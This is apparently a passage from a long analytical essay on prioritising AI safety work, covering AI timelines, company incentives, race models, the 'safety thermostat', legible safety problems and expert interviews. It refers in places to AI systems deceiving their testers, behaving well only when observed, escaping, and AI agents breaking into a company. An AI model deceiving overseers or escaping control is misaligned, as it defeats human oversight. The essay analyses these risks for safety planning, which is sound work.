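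That helps explain why the note gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once should probably focus on the shorter end of a 2-to-10-year range, because talent would be the scarce resource if AI came by 2027. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to find projects that could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years. With more time, funders can scale up gradually, and they may get a long period in which they can hire AI systems as researchers.

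For funders, the case for waiting depends mostly on how much money they would waste by rushing, because investment returns alone may not keep up with the growth of safety effort. At an illustrative return of 7% a year, money grows by about 70% between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. Over the same period, safety effort more than doubles if it grows at 10% a year and grows sixfold at 25%, so a dollar saved for later pays for a smaller share of the total.

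Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without takeover is worth 29% and 54% more, respectively, in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. For a researcher doing direct work, a two- to sixfold gap in effort outweighs either difference if returns are roughly logarithmic and the 2027 scenario isn't close to hopeless.

They don't put much weight on the percentages. They had expected the future to be most valuable on longer timelines, but the exercise made them unsure. They also left out how likely each date is, which could outweigh everything else in the comparison.

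MacAskill and Taylor think AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines. But they note that today's AI may be unusually safe because systems trained on human writing learn a good deal about human values, an advantage that a later method of building AI might lack. For work meant to improve the future rather than prevent takeover, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, they tentatively recommend planning for around 2045.

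### The case for short timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that nobody has enough evidence to commit to either short or long timelines, and that people should plan for the whole credible range. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over if misaligned and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

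In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees about the uncertainty but thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should still focus on short timelines. He argues partly from neglect, but he also thinks that short timelines are riskier, that plans are easier to fit to a world that has changed little, and that people think better about something close at hand. He gives full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and 50% within five.

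Greenblatt adds that work on short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work on long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. If so, a mistake about the date would do little harm. But work can remain useful in a later scenario without having much counterfactual impact there. A deception test built for 2028 might still work in 2035, yet by then a laboratory would probably have built one of its own. The experience of the people who built the test lasts better. As Forethought points out, direct work aimed at short timelines also trains researchers who can move on to other problems.

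*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives an example of how much leverage can matter. A student is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. She would have no impact while studying and would be 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. In conversation, Greenblatt had endorsed a rough estimate that, weighted by importance, 15% of the important decisions about AI will happen before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. If her influence would otherwise be the same throughout, she gives up 15 points and gains 40% of 45, or 18, so the degree is narrowly worth it.

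Next, tlevin assumes that her work counts three times as much before 2029, because fewer people will be helping and the situation will be easier to understand, and a third as much after 2036. Rescaling the weights to total 100 puts 44 points before 2029, so she now gives up 44 points to gain about 17.

The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. But the original comparison was so close that any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse it. If a degree would double a student's effectiveness, she should skip it only if the multiplier were above three, and then the quality of the survey would matter a great deal.

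### How much the overall risk matters

Delaney weighs the arguments on both sides in *What timelines to act on* and finds those for shorter timelines "a bit stronger". Two of the arguments he lists depend on how dangerous AI is overall.

If takeover is unlikely, most of the danger probably comes from unusually short timelines. The typical takeover might then happen on a timeline shorter than 80% of the possibilities. If takeover is very likely, the worlds that avoid it are mostly those with longer timelines, where extra work may be more likely to prevent takeover.

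Both arguments fit an S-shaped curve, on which effort has little effect when success is either very unlikely or almost certain. On the standard logistic version, a small amount of effort changes the chance of takeover about five times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%. So work on a neglected scenario has high leverage if the outcome is still uncertain despite the neglect. If the chance of takeover is already 95%, work on a safer and more crowded scenario could achieve more. People who agree that hardly anyone would be working on safety in a 2027 transition can therefore still disagree about whether to prepare for one.

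Delaney tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timelines. For Greenblatt, that is around 2029. For Ord, who gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, it is somewhere between 2031 and 2038. Their medians differ by about seven years, although they are forecasting different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Moving from the median to the 30th percentile shifts each forecast by less than that. The dispute about when AI will arrive may therefore matter more for choosing a project than the dispute about leverage.

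### Neglected by whom?

The claim that a scenario is neglected becomes less true as people act on it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord already thought the safety community had sensibly concentrated on fast takeoffs. In 2026, Ord thought that governments and society were doing far too little about early AI, but that the people already working on the problem were hedging strongly against it. He suspected that some had gone beyond hedging and were betting that AI would arrive early.

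One reader of tlevin's essay disagreed, arguing that many researchers study problems other than alignment as though there were decades to solve them, and that almost none of their reports cover what would happen if AI came soon. The reader also thought too few people were trying to delay AI, since alignment research is less likely to succeed in time if AI comes early. But tlevin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from the one his leverage weights imply.

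Nobody in this exchange counts how much safety work targets each scenario, and such a count would need careful interpretation. Most of today's safety work may be aimed at early AI, yet an early transition could still receive much less work in total than a late one because there is less time to do it. An individual's leverage depends on that total. But if nearly everyone has already chosen the early scenario, the next person may find that the best projects there are taken and that no one is working on a slower scenario.

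Speaking to Wiblin (2026) in July, Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more neglected, more concrete, and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. He still rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and preferred that people specialise in different timelines. Delaney would divide the work similarly, with people at leading AI companies and in key government posts planning for very short timelines, and school pupils planning for longer ones.

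### Can work for longer timelines wait?

Delaney points out that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse. Taken further, this becomes an argument for working only on early AI now, since there will be time to do the other work later if AI turns out to be far off, but not if it is close.

Suppose a planner has 100 researchers, and AI will arrive in either five years or ten, with a 20% chance that it is five. If AI hasn't arrived after five years, all the researchers can work on the later scenario, so the planner has 1,000 researcher-years to divide between the two. Under logarithmic returns, each scenario should get a share equal to its probability, so the early one should get 200 researcher-years. These must all come from the 500 available in the first five years, so 40% of the researchers should be working on the early scenario now, which is twice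 its probability.

If three times as many researchers will be available in the second five years, the total rises to 2,000 researcher-years and the early scenario's share to 400, so 80% of today's researchers should work on early AI. The prospect of later help is a strong reason to postpone long-timeline work, but in both cases the planner still assigns some of today's researchers to it.

The calculation also assumes that a year spent on the later scenario is equally useful whenever it happens, but some projects are better done later. AI tools are making technical research quicker, so *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares these projects to a space probe launched in 2040 that overtakes one launched in 2025. An engineer whose project isn't time-sensitive loses little by waiting, and anyone who would have replaced her can wait too.

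Other work takes a long time no matter how many people join in. Suppose a training programme needs eight years to turn students into officials senior enough to have influence. If AI is coming in year ten, the programme has to start by year two. But the planner learns only after five years whether AI came early, which is three years too late to start. Forethought gives similar examples: outreach to school and university students, support for junior politicians who may later hold higher office, and building a strong AI safety community in China. Forethought says outright that people cannot put off all such work without some loss.

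Some cases come from Ord's own career. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also once thought it was too late to write another book. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance that AI comes first at only one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

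That 80% accounts for the risk of missing the deadline but not for replaceability. Somebody else would probably have started a field of AI governance once governments began asking for advice, and Ord doesn't estimate how much later or how much worse it would have been. He says that AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected in future, and that in some cases this is a stronger reason to do direct work now than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once timelines are considered.

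International agreements may be another case where an early start matters. Ord told Wiblin that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers, they came up with the idea of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find such ideas only after long thought, and that many of those who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. With more people working on the problem, someone might have had the bomber idea sooner. But both governments also had to accept destroying weapons they had already paid for, and a larger research team would not necessarily have made that happen sooner.

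## What company incentives and government pressure would supply

In the slower scenarios, AI companies would do much of the later safety work. How much they do depends largely on what pays.

### Where a company stops paying

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect a company to stop funding safety once another dollar spent on it would earn less than a dollar spent elsewhere, such as on making its AI systems more capable. Safety work earns a return by attracting customers, protecting the company's reputation and helping it avoid lawsuits and fines.

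A company leaves harms to other people out of this calculation unless something makes it count them. Suppose a deception test costs $1 million and would prevent an expected $10 million of harm, of which $500,000 would fall on the company. The company won't build it. If courts made the company pay for half of the harm to everyone else, the test would save it $5.25 million, and it would build the test unless spending another million on capabilities earned even more. Askell and colleagues illustrate harm to others with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers who had no say in the purchase.

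Markets reward safety when buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, when the company knows how safe its own product is, and when it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Askell and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't inspect aviation software. They can wait to see which systems fail, but that works poorly if the first serious failure is irreversible. Liability is also limited. No court would be left to hear claims after an AI takeover, and even in a lesser disaster a company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $100 billion has reason to count at most a tenth of $1 trillion in damage.

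These incentives are weakest when AI develops quickly. If one leap in capability could put a company years ahead of its rivals, its reward no longer depends on satisfied customers, and the law may be too slow to catch up. This is a reason to expect companies to do little safety work by default in a fast takeoff, even if they could afford to do a lot. Askell and colleagues think that in this case, oversight before release would help more than penalties afterwards.

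They assume that companies care only about profit, but only as a worst case. Many people at AI companies care about what their products do, which nearly always pushes the companies towards more safety.

Competition can lead companies to invest more in preventing everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms such as travel agencies that build chatbots on another company's AI model. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations costs its agency money. Competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work saves the agencies. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, but a test for deception would mostly concern the underlying AI model, so outside work on such a test may be harder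 to replace than outside work on a particular chatbot.

Governments can raise the minimum level of safety. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one can slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak standard can backfire when a general-purpose developer invests first and specialists then adapt its technology. Tsoy models competition and bargaining directly and finds no such effect. Whether a weak standard helps or backfires therefore depends on how the industry works.

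### A race in which safety costs speed

Companies also watch each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

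Each team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, $1-e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ is the teams' enmity, which runs from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

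$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With three teams, maximum enmity and $\mu=1$, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. A smaller $\mu$ means that shortcuts matter more relative to skill, so the teams take more of them.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two teams matters. When the leader's safety level is $s$, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, $s=\Delta/e$. At maximum enmity ($e=1$), a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. Without outside help, a leader therefore supplies far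 less safety in a close race than when its lead is secure.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams gamble more. With $\mu=1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
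| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest here, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble.

The model has no outside researchers, but suppose we add one who gives every team a finished safety measure worth 0.2 that doesn't slow them down. In the version where nobody knows any team's capability, the same calculation now gives $s+0.2=\mu/(en)$. Three teams that would have chosen a safety level of 0.33 without her cut back to 0.13 and go faster. The chance of disaster is still two thirds, so displacement is one.

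If shortcuts matter far more than skill ($\mu=0.1$), the teams would have chosen a safety level of only 0.03. They can't cut that below zero, so total safety rises to 0.2, and displacement is about 17%.

She does better by reducing how much safety slows the teams down. If every precaution slows them half as much, the effect is the same as doubling $\mu$, and the teams choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. One example would be a deception test that takes an hour instead of a week. Real safety measures are less interchangeable than they are in this model. *notes on risk compensation* discusses the same tendency to respond to safety work by taking more risks, and cautions that a model containing only this tendency isn't realistic for any field.

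### When everyone shares the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. Each wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main calculation, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Putting the same limit on the share of computing power each company uses for capabilities research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

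Ideal liability would make each company bear the whole danger, but this would close only part of that gap. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap on average, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed.

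In Gan's model, doing more safety work without slowing the race helps much less than slowing it. Requiring all the companies to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model the race would continue as before.

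One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Some worry that voluntary safety tests could even do harm, because cautious companies would adopt them and fall behind careless ones. In Gan's calculations, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less, though they may not if the prize is structured differently. It is therefore hard to predict whether the leading company would be more or less careful after a new voluntary test is introduced.

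*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when companies would hold back without a rule requiring it. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises steadily. Once the leading firm's AI passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if that danger is low. If it is high, racing isn't stable, and they can sustain a policy of waiting for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

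Outside safety work can therefore encourage either restraint or racing. Work that makes the threshold advance faster also makes restraint easier to sustain, so the firms add to the researcher's contribution and displacement is negative. But if her work makes it less dangerous to be a given distance ahead of the threshold, the firms have less to fear from racing. The model takes the threshold's speed as given, so it can't show who would have paid for the research.

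Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a company's rivals see its new capabilities only after a delay, it can build up a lead before they respond. People also seem to react strongly to what their rivals have just done. In the laboratory AI race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Raising the risk to the players had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

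The number of companies also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, companies race to build AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) even though they expect that getting it would leave them worse off. It also finds that when the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety.

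*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early, but that they may instead wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that waits looks cautious, but it may be doing very little safety research of its own.

### Is commercially useful safety work worth nothing?

The marginal argument seems to imply that safety work useful to an AI company has roughly zero counterfactual impact if the company would have funded safety up to the same point anyway. This applies whether the person doing it works for the company or not.

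Suppose a company would put 5% of any extra money into safety and the rest into capabilities. If someone gives it $1 million worth of safety work that it was about to pay for, the company saves $1 million and spends $50,000 of that on safety and $950,000 on capabilities. Total safety work rises by only $50,000, so displacement is 95%. The net effect could be negative, since most of the saving speeds up the race.

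A talented employee who works for less than her replacement would have cost has the same effect on a smaller scale, and published work can save money at every company that uses it. But companies spend far less on safety than on capabilities, so such savings probably add only a little speed.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) make a more moderate version of the point in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. They argue that alignment work both reduces risk and makes AI more useful, and that companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. Governments and charities that fund such work might therefore only replace company spending. They recommend that these funders favour the projects that reduce large-scale risk the most relative to how much they increase usefulness. A funder who follows this advice would rank a test for models that behave well only under observation above a test that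 finds polite but wrong answers.

The value of her work is zero only if the company adjusts fully and in time. Companies set budgets in advance, hire slowly and often don't know what they need until something goes wrong. If a company would have built the deception test a year later, her work still makes the test available a year earlier. That extra year adds little when the danger is far off, but it may be most of the test's value in a fast takeoff.

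People's motives also affect what they build. Two people with the same job title may produce different work if one wants to know whether the model deceives people and the other wants it to pass the test. The second might train away the visible symptom and leave a model that hides the problem better. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work could create a false sense of security in this way, leading others to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Someone who cares about preventing AI takeover may therefore make a difference even in a job that the company would have filled anyway.

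So the claim is a fair reason to hesitate before funding something that a company would probably release within a few months, but it applies much less to work on dangers that won't hurt the company until it is too late.

### The safety thermostat

Default effort may also respond to visible warning signs. These raise concern among companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces the warning signs, and concern fades. On this view, safety effort behaves like a thermostat. If an outsider's work reduces the warning signs, others do less safety work, and she has changed very little overall.

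How little depends on how sensitive the thermostat is. Let $D$ be the trouble that people would see if nobody did any safety work, $E$ the effort of companies and governments, and $x$ an outsider's effort. Visible trouble is $D-E-x$. If companies and governments supply $k$ units of effort for each unit of visible trouble, then $E=k(D-E-x)$, and total effort is

$$E+x=\frac{kD+x}{1+k}.$$

Her displacement is $k/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of units of effort others supply for each unit of visible trouble. Displacement is 50% if they supply one unit and 80% if they supply four. Outside work becomes useless only if their response is unlimited. The calculation also assumes that everyone responds immediately, but budgets and laws take time to change, so this response matters most in slow scenarios.

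It also responds only to visible trouble. If the researcher reduces a danger that nobody has noticed, concern stays where it was, and others don't cut back. Work that hides trouble without removing it does harm, because others then do less. With $k=1$, hiding ten units of trouble leads others to withdraw five units of real effort. A model that has learned only to seem friendly may have this effect.

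Some people go further and conclude that preventing small incidents could be harmful, at least until AI systems are capable enough to take over. Before then, a frightening but containable incident might lead to strict laws or an international treaty, whereas afterwards the next failure might be the takeover itself. Companies have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a larger incident might prompt governments to act too. On this reasoning, companies should hold back some measures for containing untrustworthy AI until they are really needed.

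This conclusion is much less well supported than the thermostat itself. It requires somebody to know when AI has become capable of takeover, and they could get this wrong if a model conceals a capability. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of leading to rules that cut the risk of takeover by five percentage points. Allowing it to happen then reduces the risk by half a percentage point on average. If more than one such incident in 200 were uncontainable, the added risk would outweigh this benefit, even before counting the victims of the other incidents. Measures that nobody has used before may also fail when companies switch them on.

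Researchers can also provide warnings without letting a model hurt anyone, for example by catching it deceiving its testers in a laboratory and publishing the result. A published result will probably frighten politicians less than a real break-in would, but work that reveals problems partly avoids the thermostat effect, because it raises concern while the default effort is still low.

Political work that turns concern into law may escape it too, but if charities spend more on lobbying for safety rules, AI companies may spend more on lobbying against them.

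### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that some safety work that looks useful may do harm. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand, so they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until the problem is solved. They may allow deployment despite an illegible problem because they do not recognise or understand it.

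Anyone who solves a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Wei Dai thinks such work has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. Once the problem becomes legible, further work on solving it may do harm, so researchers should be ready to move on.

Guest and colleagues describe a related "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society. Suppose deployment earns a company $10 billion, and an accident would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $950 billion. The company deploys once the chance of an accident falls below 20%. If we count only these sums, deployment is worthwhile for society only below 1%. Safety work that reduces the chance from 30% to 10% makes the world worse off, because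 the company then deploys. Further work that reduces it to 0.5% makes the world much better off.

Wei Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy AI until legible problems are solved. One commenter on the post called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because leaders keep going even though alignment problems are plainly unsolved. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter thought people under the right incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems. If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a legible problem just makes the deployed system safer.

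The race models support these doubts. A leader with no close rival can wait for a solution, but in a close race it may lose by waiting. So work on legible problems should be more useful in close races, and the harm that Wei Dai describes should be more likely when a careful company has a comfortable lead.

Replaceability limits the harm even where leaders do wait. A company that can't deploy until it solves a problem has a very strong reason to pay for the solution. Suppose 200 people are already working on the problem and need two more years. If the work divides evenly, one more researcher would bring deployment forward by less than four days, so she would do little good or harm. A hundred more would bring it forward by eight months, unless the company hired fewer people in response, so a movement or a large funder has more reason to worry than one person does.

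A third commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which is that we shouldn't make something better if other people will respond badly. The usual answer is that "good things are good". Wei Dai replied that the case against capabilities research is similar in form, because a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reply shows that we can't dismiss such arguments outright, but it doesn't show how strongly people respond in this case.

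People also disagree about which problems matter. Legible problems may be legible because they are important, in which case the argument would send scarce researchers after obscure questions that others have neglected for good reason. Work on some legible problems may also help with harder ones later. Wei Dai credits Christiano with the counterargument that training models on human feedback might teach researchers what they need for harder alignment problems. Wei Dai responds by asking whether some less legible problems would still be better and safer to aim for. The commenter who distrusted the form of the argument worried instead that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

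Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Wei Dai acknowledges. A company's safety team may understand a problem that its chief executive has never heard of, and the chief executive may understand it years before a legislature does. Trying to solve a partly legible problem may be a good way to get it noticed. For example, company leaders may ignore an essay arguing that a model could behave well only when observed, but they will find it harder to ignore the deception test if it catches their own model doing so.

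## Expert estimates of how each scenario goes without extra effort

Instead of inferring companies' behaviour from their incentives, some researchers have asked people who know the field how AI development would go if those most worried about it made no extra effort.

### The AI Impacts interviews

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, interviewed five people who were fairly optimistic that AI would be safe by default. They were Christiano, the Berkeley doctoral students Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five seemed to expect AI to improve without sudden jumps.

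In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah put the chance that things go well by default at about 90%. He expected AI to fail in small ways before it could fail in ways that kill everyone, and he expected AI researchers to fix the cause rather than patch the symptom. He gave fairness as an example. After people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers studied the problem extensively, though companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime. He would also be very surprised if the first AI to deceive people deliberately were the one that caused extinction. If he is right, laboratories will see a less harmful case first, and some will probably build a test for deception in response.

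This optimism depends heavily on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, maybe more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. His overall risk estimate of about 10% implies that he gave such a leap at most a one in seven chance.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm if there were no safety movement outside the ordinary research community. He thought the movement would cut this to 30–40% if it kept growing at its current pace, and to 10–20% at best. Yet he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out without a safety community. These answers are compatible because the interviewers asked about a significant *risk*, which may never turn into harm. The movement's effect on the chance of a catastrophe could be much smaller than 30 percentage points.

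Gleave also divided the possibilities by how hard the problem is. He gave about a 10% chance that it is so hard that probably nothing would help, a view he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. He gave a 20–30% chance that developers would solve it anyway unless they were completely careless. That left 60–70% for cases in which the work of the movement as a whole might matter.

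He expected much of the default effort to come from people who had never heard of AI safety. For example, an engineer who can't get a robot to do what she wants might invent a better way of teaching it. But he doubted that the research community would put much effort into reliable systems until it faced strong commercial or outside pressure. His largest reason for optimism, at 40%, was that he found the arguments for AI risk unconvincing. Another 35–40% came from the hope that other researchers would solve the problem, or take more interest as it got closer. A low estimate of risk can therefore reflect a belief that others will do the work, or that little work is needed.

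In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. He thought that understanding the problem really well in advance might cut this to 5%. He imagined a thousand people working full time for 20 years, and guessed that one more person could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value.

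But a thousandth is the average share. Suppose ten people would have worked on the problem anyway, returns are logarithmic, and expanding the field to a thousand people produces the whole five-point reduction. Then the first newcomer contributes about 20 times the average, and the last contributes about a fifth of it.

Hanson questioned the case for starting safety work early. That case had rested on a very fast takeoff, and he thought people overestimated the chance of one. He told Bergal and her colleagues that more people had since distanced themselves from that scenario, but that he had not heard as many new reasons for doing the work early. Gleave described a common feeling among AI researchers that hundreds of times more people would work on safety nearer the time, and he thought this was a reason to do groundwork early that those people could use.

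Soon after the interviews, Shah became less optimistic that developers could avoid racing each other, mostly because of conversations with AI governance researchers, but he was still broadly optimistic. In a later interview with Wiblin, he called company safety teams probably the biggest force for making AI systems safe on a technical level. This fits his earlier view that developers would fix their own problems, but it also makes it harder to define what would happen without extra effort. Shah himself was studying AI safety at Berkeley in 2019 and later joined Google DeepMind. Without the safety movement, companies would have lacked some of the researchers who were expected to fix these problems anyway.

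Gleave now runs FAR.AI, a safety organisation that, among other work, encourages people to enter the field. In 2019 he was unsure whether safety researchers should do this or wait for others to become interested on their own. *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a later interview with him on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes the conversation as cautiously optimistic, which is close to how he sounded in 2019.

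### Who would be willing to act

The interviewees mostly divided the possible futures by how fast AI would improve. But developers with the same amount of time can use it very differently. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguishes four levels of willingness to act on misalignment:

- **Safety case.** The developer is careful enough that, if every developer did the same, the total risk would be minimal. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean a less than 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try hard.
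- **Rushed but reasonable.** The developer wants to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well.
- **Rushed and unreasonable.** The developer is bad at safety and makes little effort.
- **Existential war.** The developer is fighting an enemy and doesn't mind whether it loses to the enemy or to AI. This is the maximum enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Shah had doubted that rivals would go this far, since extinction is worse than losing a race.

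Other writers have described worlds with more political will than any of these. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, in which the United States shows unusual foresight and determination in trying to avoid a badly controlled surge in AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher planned for four possible futures and preferred one they call "Off Switch and Halt". *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* notes in its favour that it depends on the fewest conditions. The number of conditions is only a rough guide to its chances, though, because three independent conditions with a 70% chance each are more likely to all hold than a single condition with a 10% chance.

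Shlegeris focuses on a rushed and unreasonable company. It occasionally talks about AI risk, but only ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. They can do what they like as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Anything they do that makes their colleagues' work harder will be undone. He finds this situation "scarily plausible". It could arise because the leading company is this careless, or because several companies have powerful AI at once and some of them are careless.

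He thinks ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially, and that worried people outside the company, who would far outnumber them, could help by doing research for them to use. He suggests that if the careless company is in the lead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over making their own products safer.

If several companies are level, the ten should stop producing research for everyone and try to prevent their own employer from causing a disaster, since only the public research can be done by staff elsewhere. For the same reason, Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies with very few safety staff. He thinks one more person makes much less difference to implementing safety measures at Anthropic, where many colleagues would try to do the same.

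Shah was more sceptical in the comments. He thought almost nothing useful could be done without making someone else's work harder, except perhaps checking on the company's internal use of AI after the fact. If the ten were 1% of a company's researchers, he would expect them to get perhaps 0.3% of its computing power, because the company would value their work less than other people's, but he thought they could still do useful safety work with that. He also saw no reason to assume the ten would be well chosen, and someone replied that at least some of them would need political skills that are rare among AI safety researchers.

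Another commenter suggested that even these ten might not be there. A company could decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them, or it could use AI to automate so much of its work that a small trusted group builds the most powerful systems in secret.

### Neglected but out of reach

Shlegeris doesn't say how likely each level is or how likely AI takeover would be at it, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a large programme of outside research would halve the risk of takeover at every level, as long as the developer used the results and nobody else would have produced them. (Gleave and Christiano both guessed that advance work could cut the risks they had in mind by about half.)

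The chance that others would have done the research in time is 80% at the safety-case level, 60% with a rushed but reasonable developer, 20% with a rushed and unreasonable one, and 0% in an existential war. For the same four scenarios, the chance that the developer uses the results is 90%, 60%, 20% and 1%. The last three columns show the expected reduction in total takeover risk, in percentage points.

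| Level | Probability | Takeover risk | No discounts | Discounted for default effort | Also discounted for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | 10% | 6% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rushed but reasonable | 35% | 30% | 5.25 | 2.10 | 1.26 |
| Rushed and unreasonable | 40% | 50% | 10.00 | 8.00 | 1.60 |
| Existential war | 15% | 70% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0.05 |

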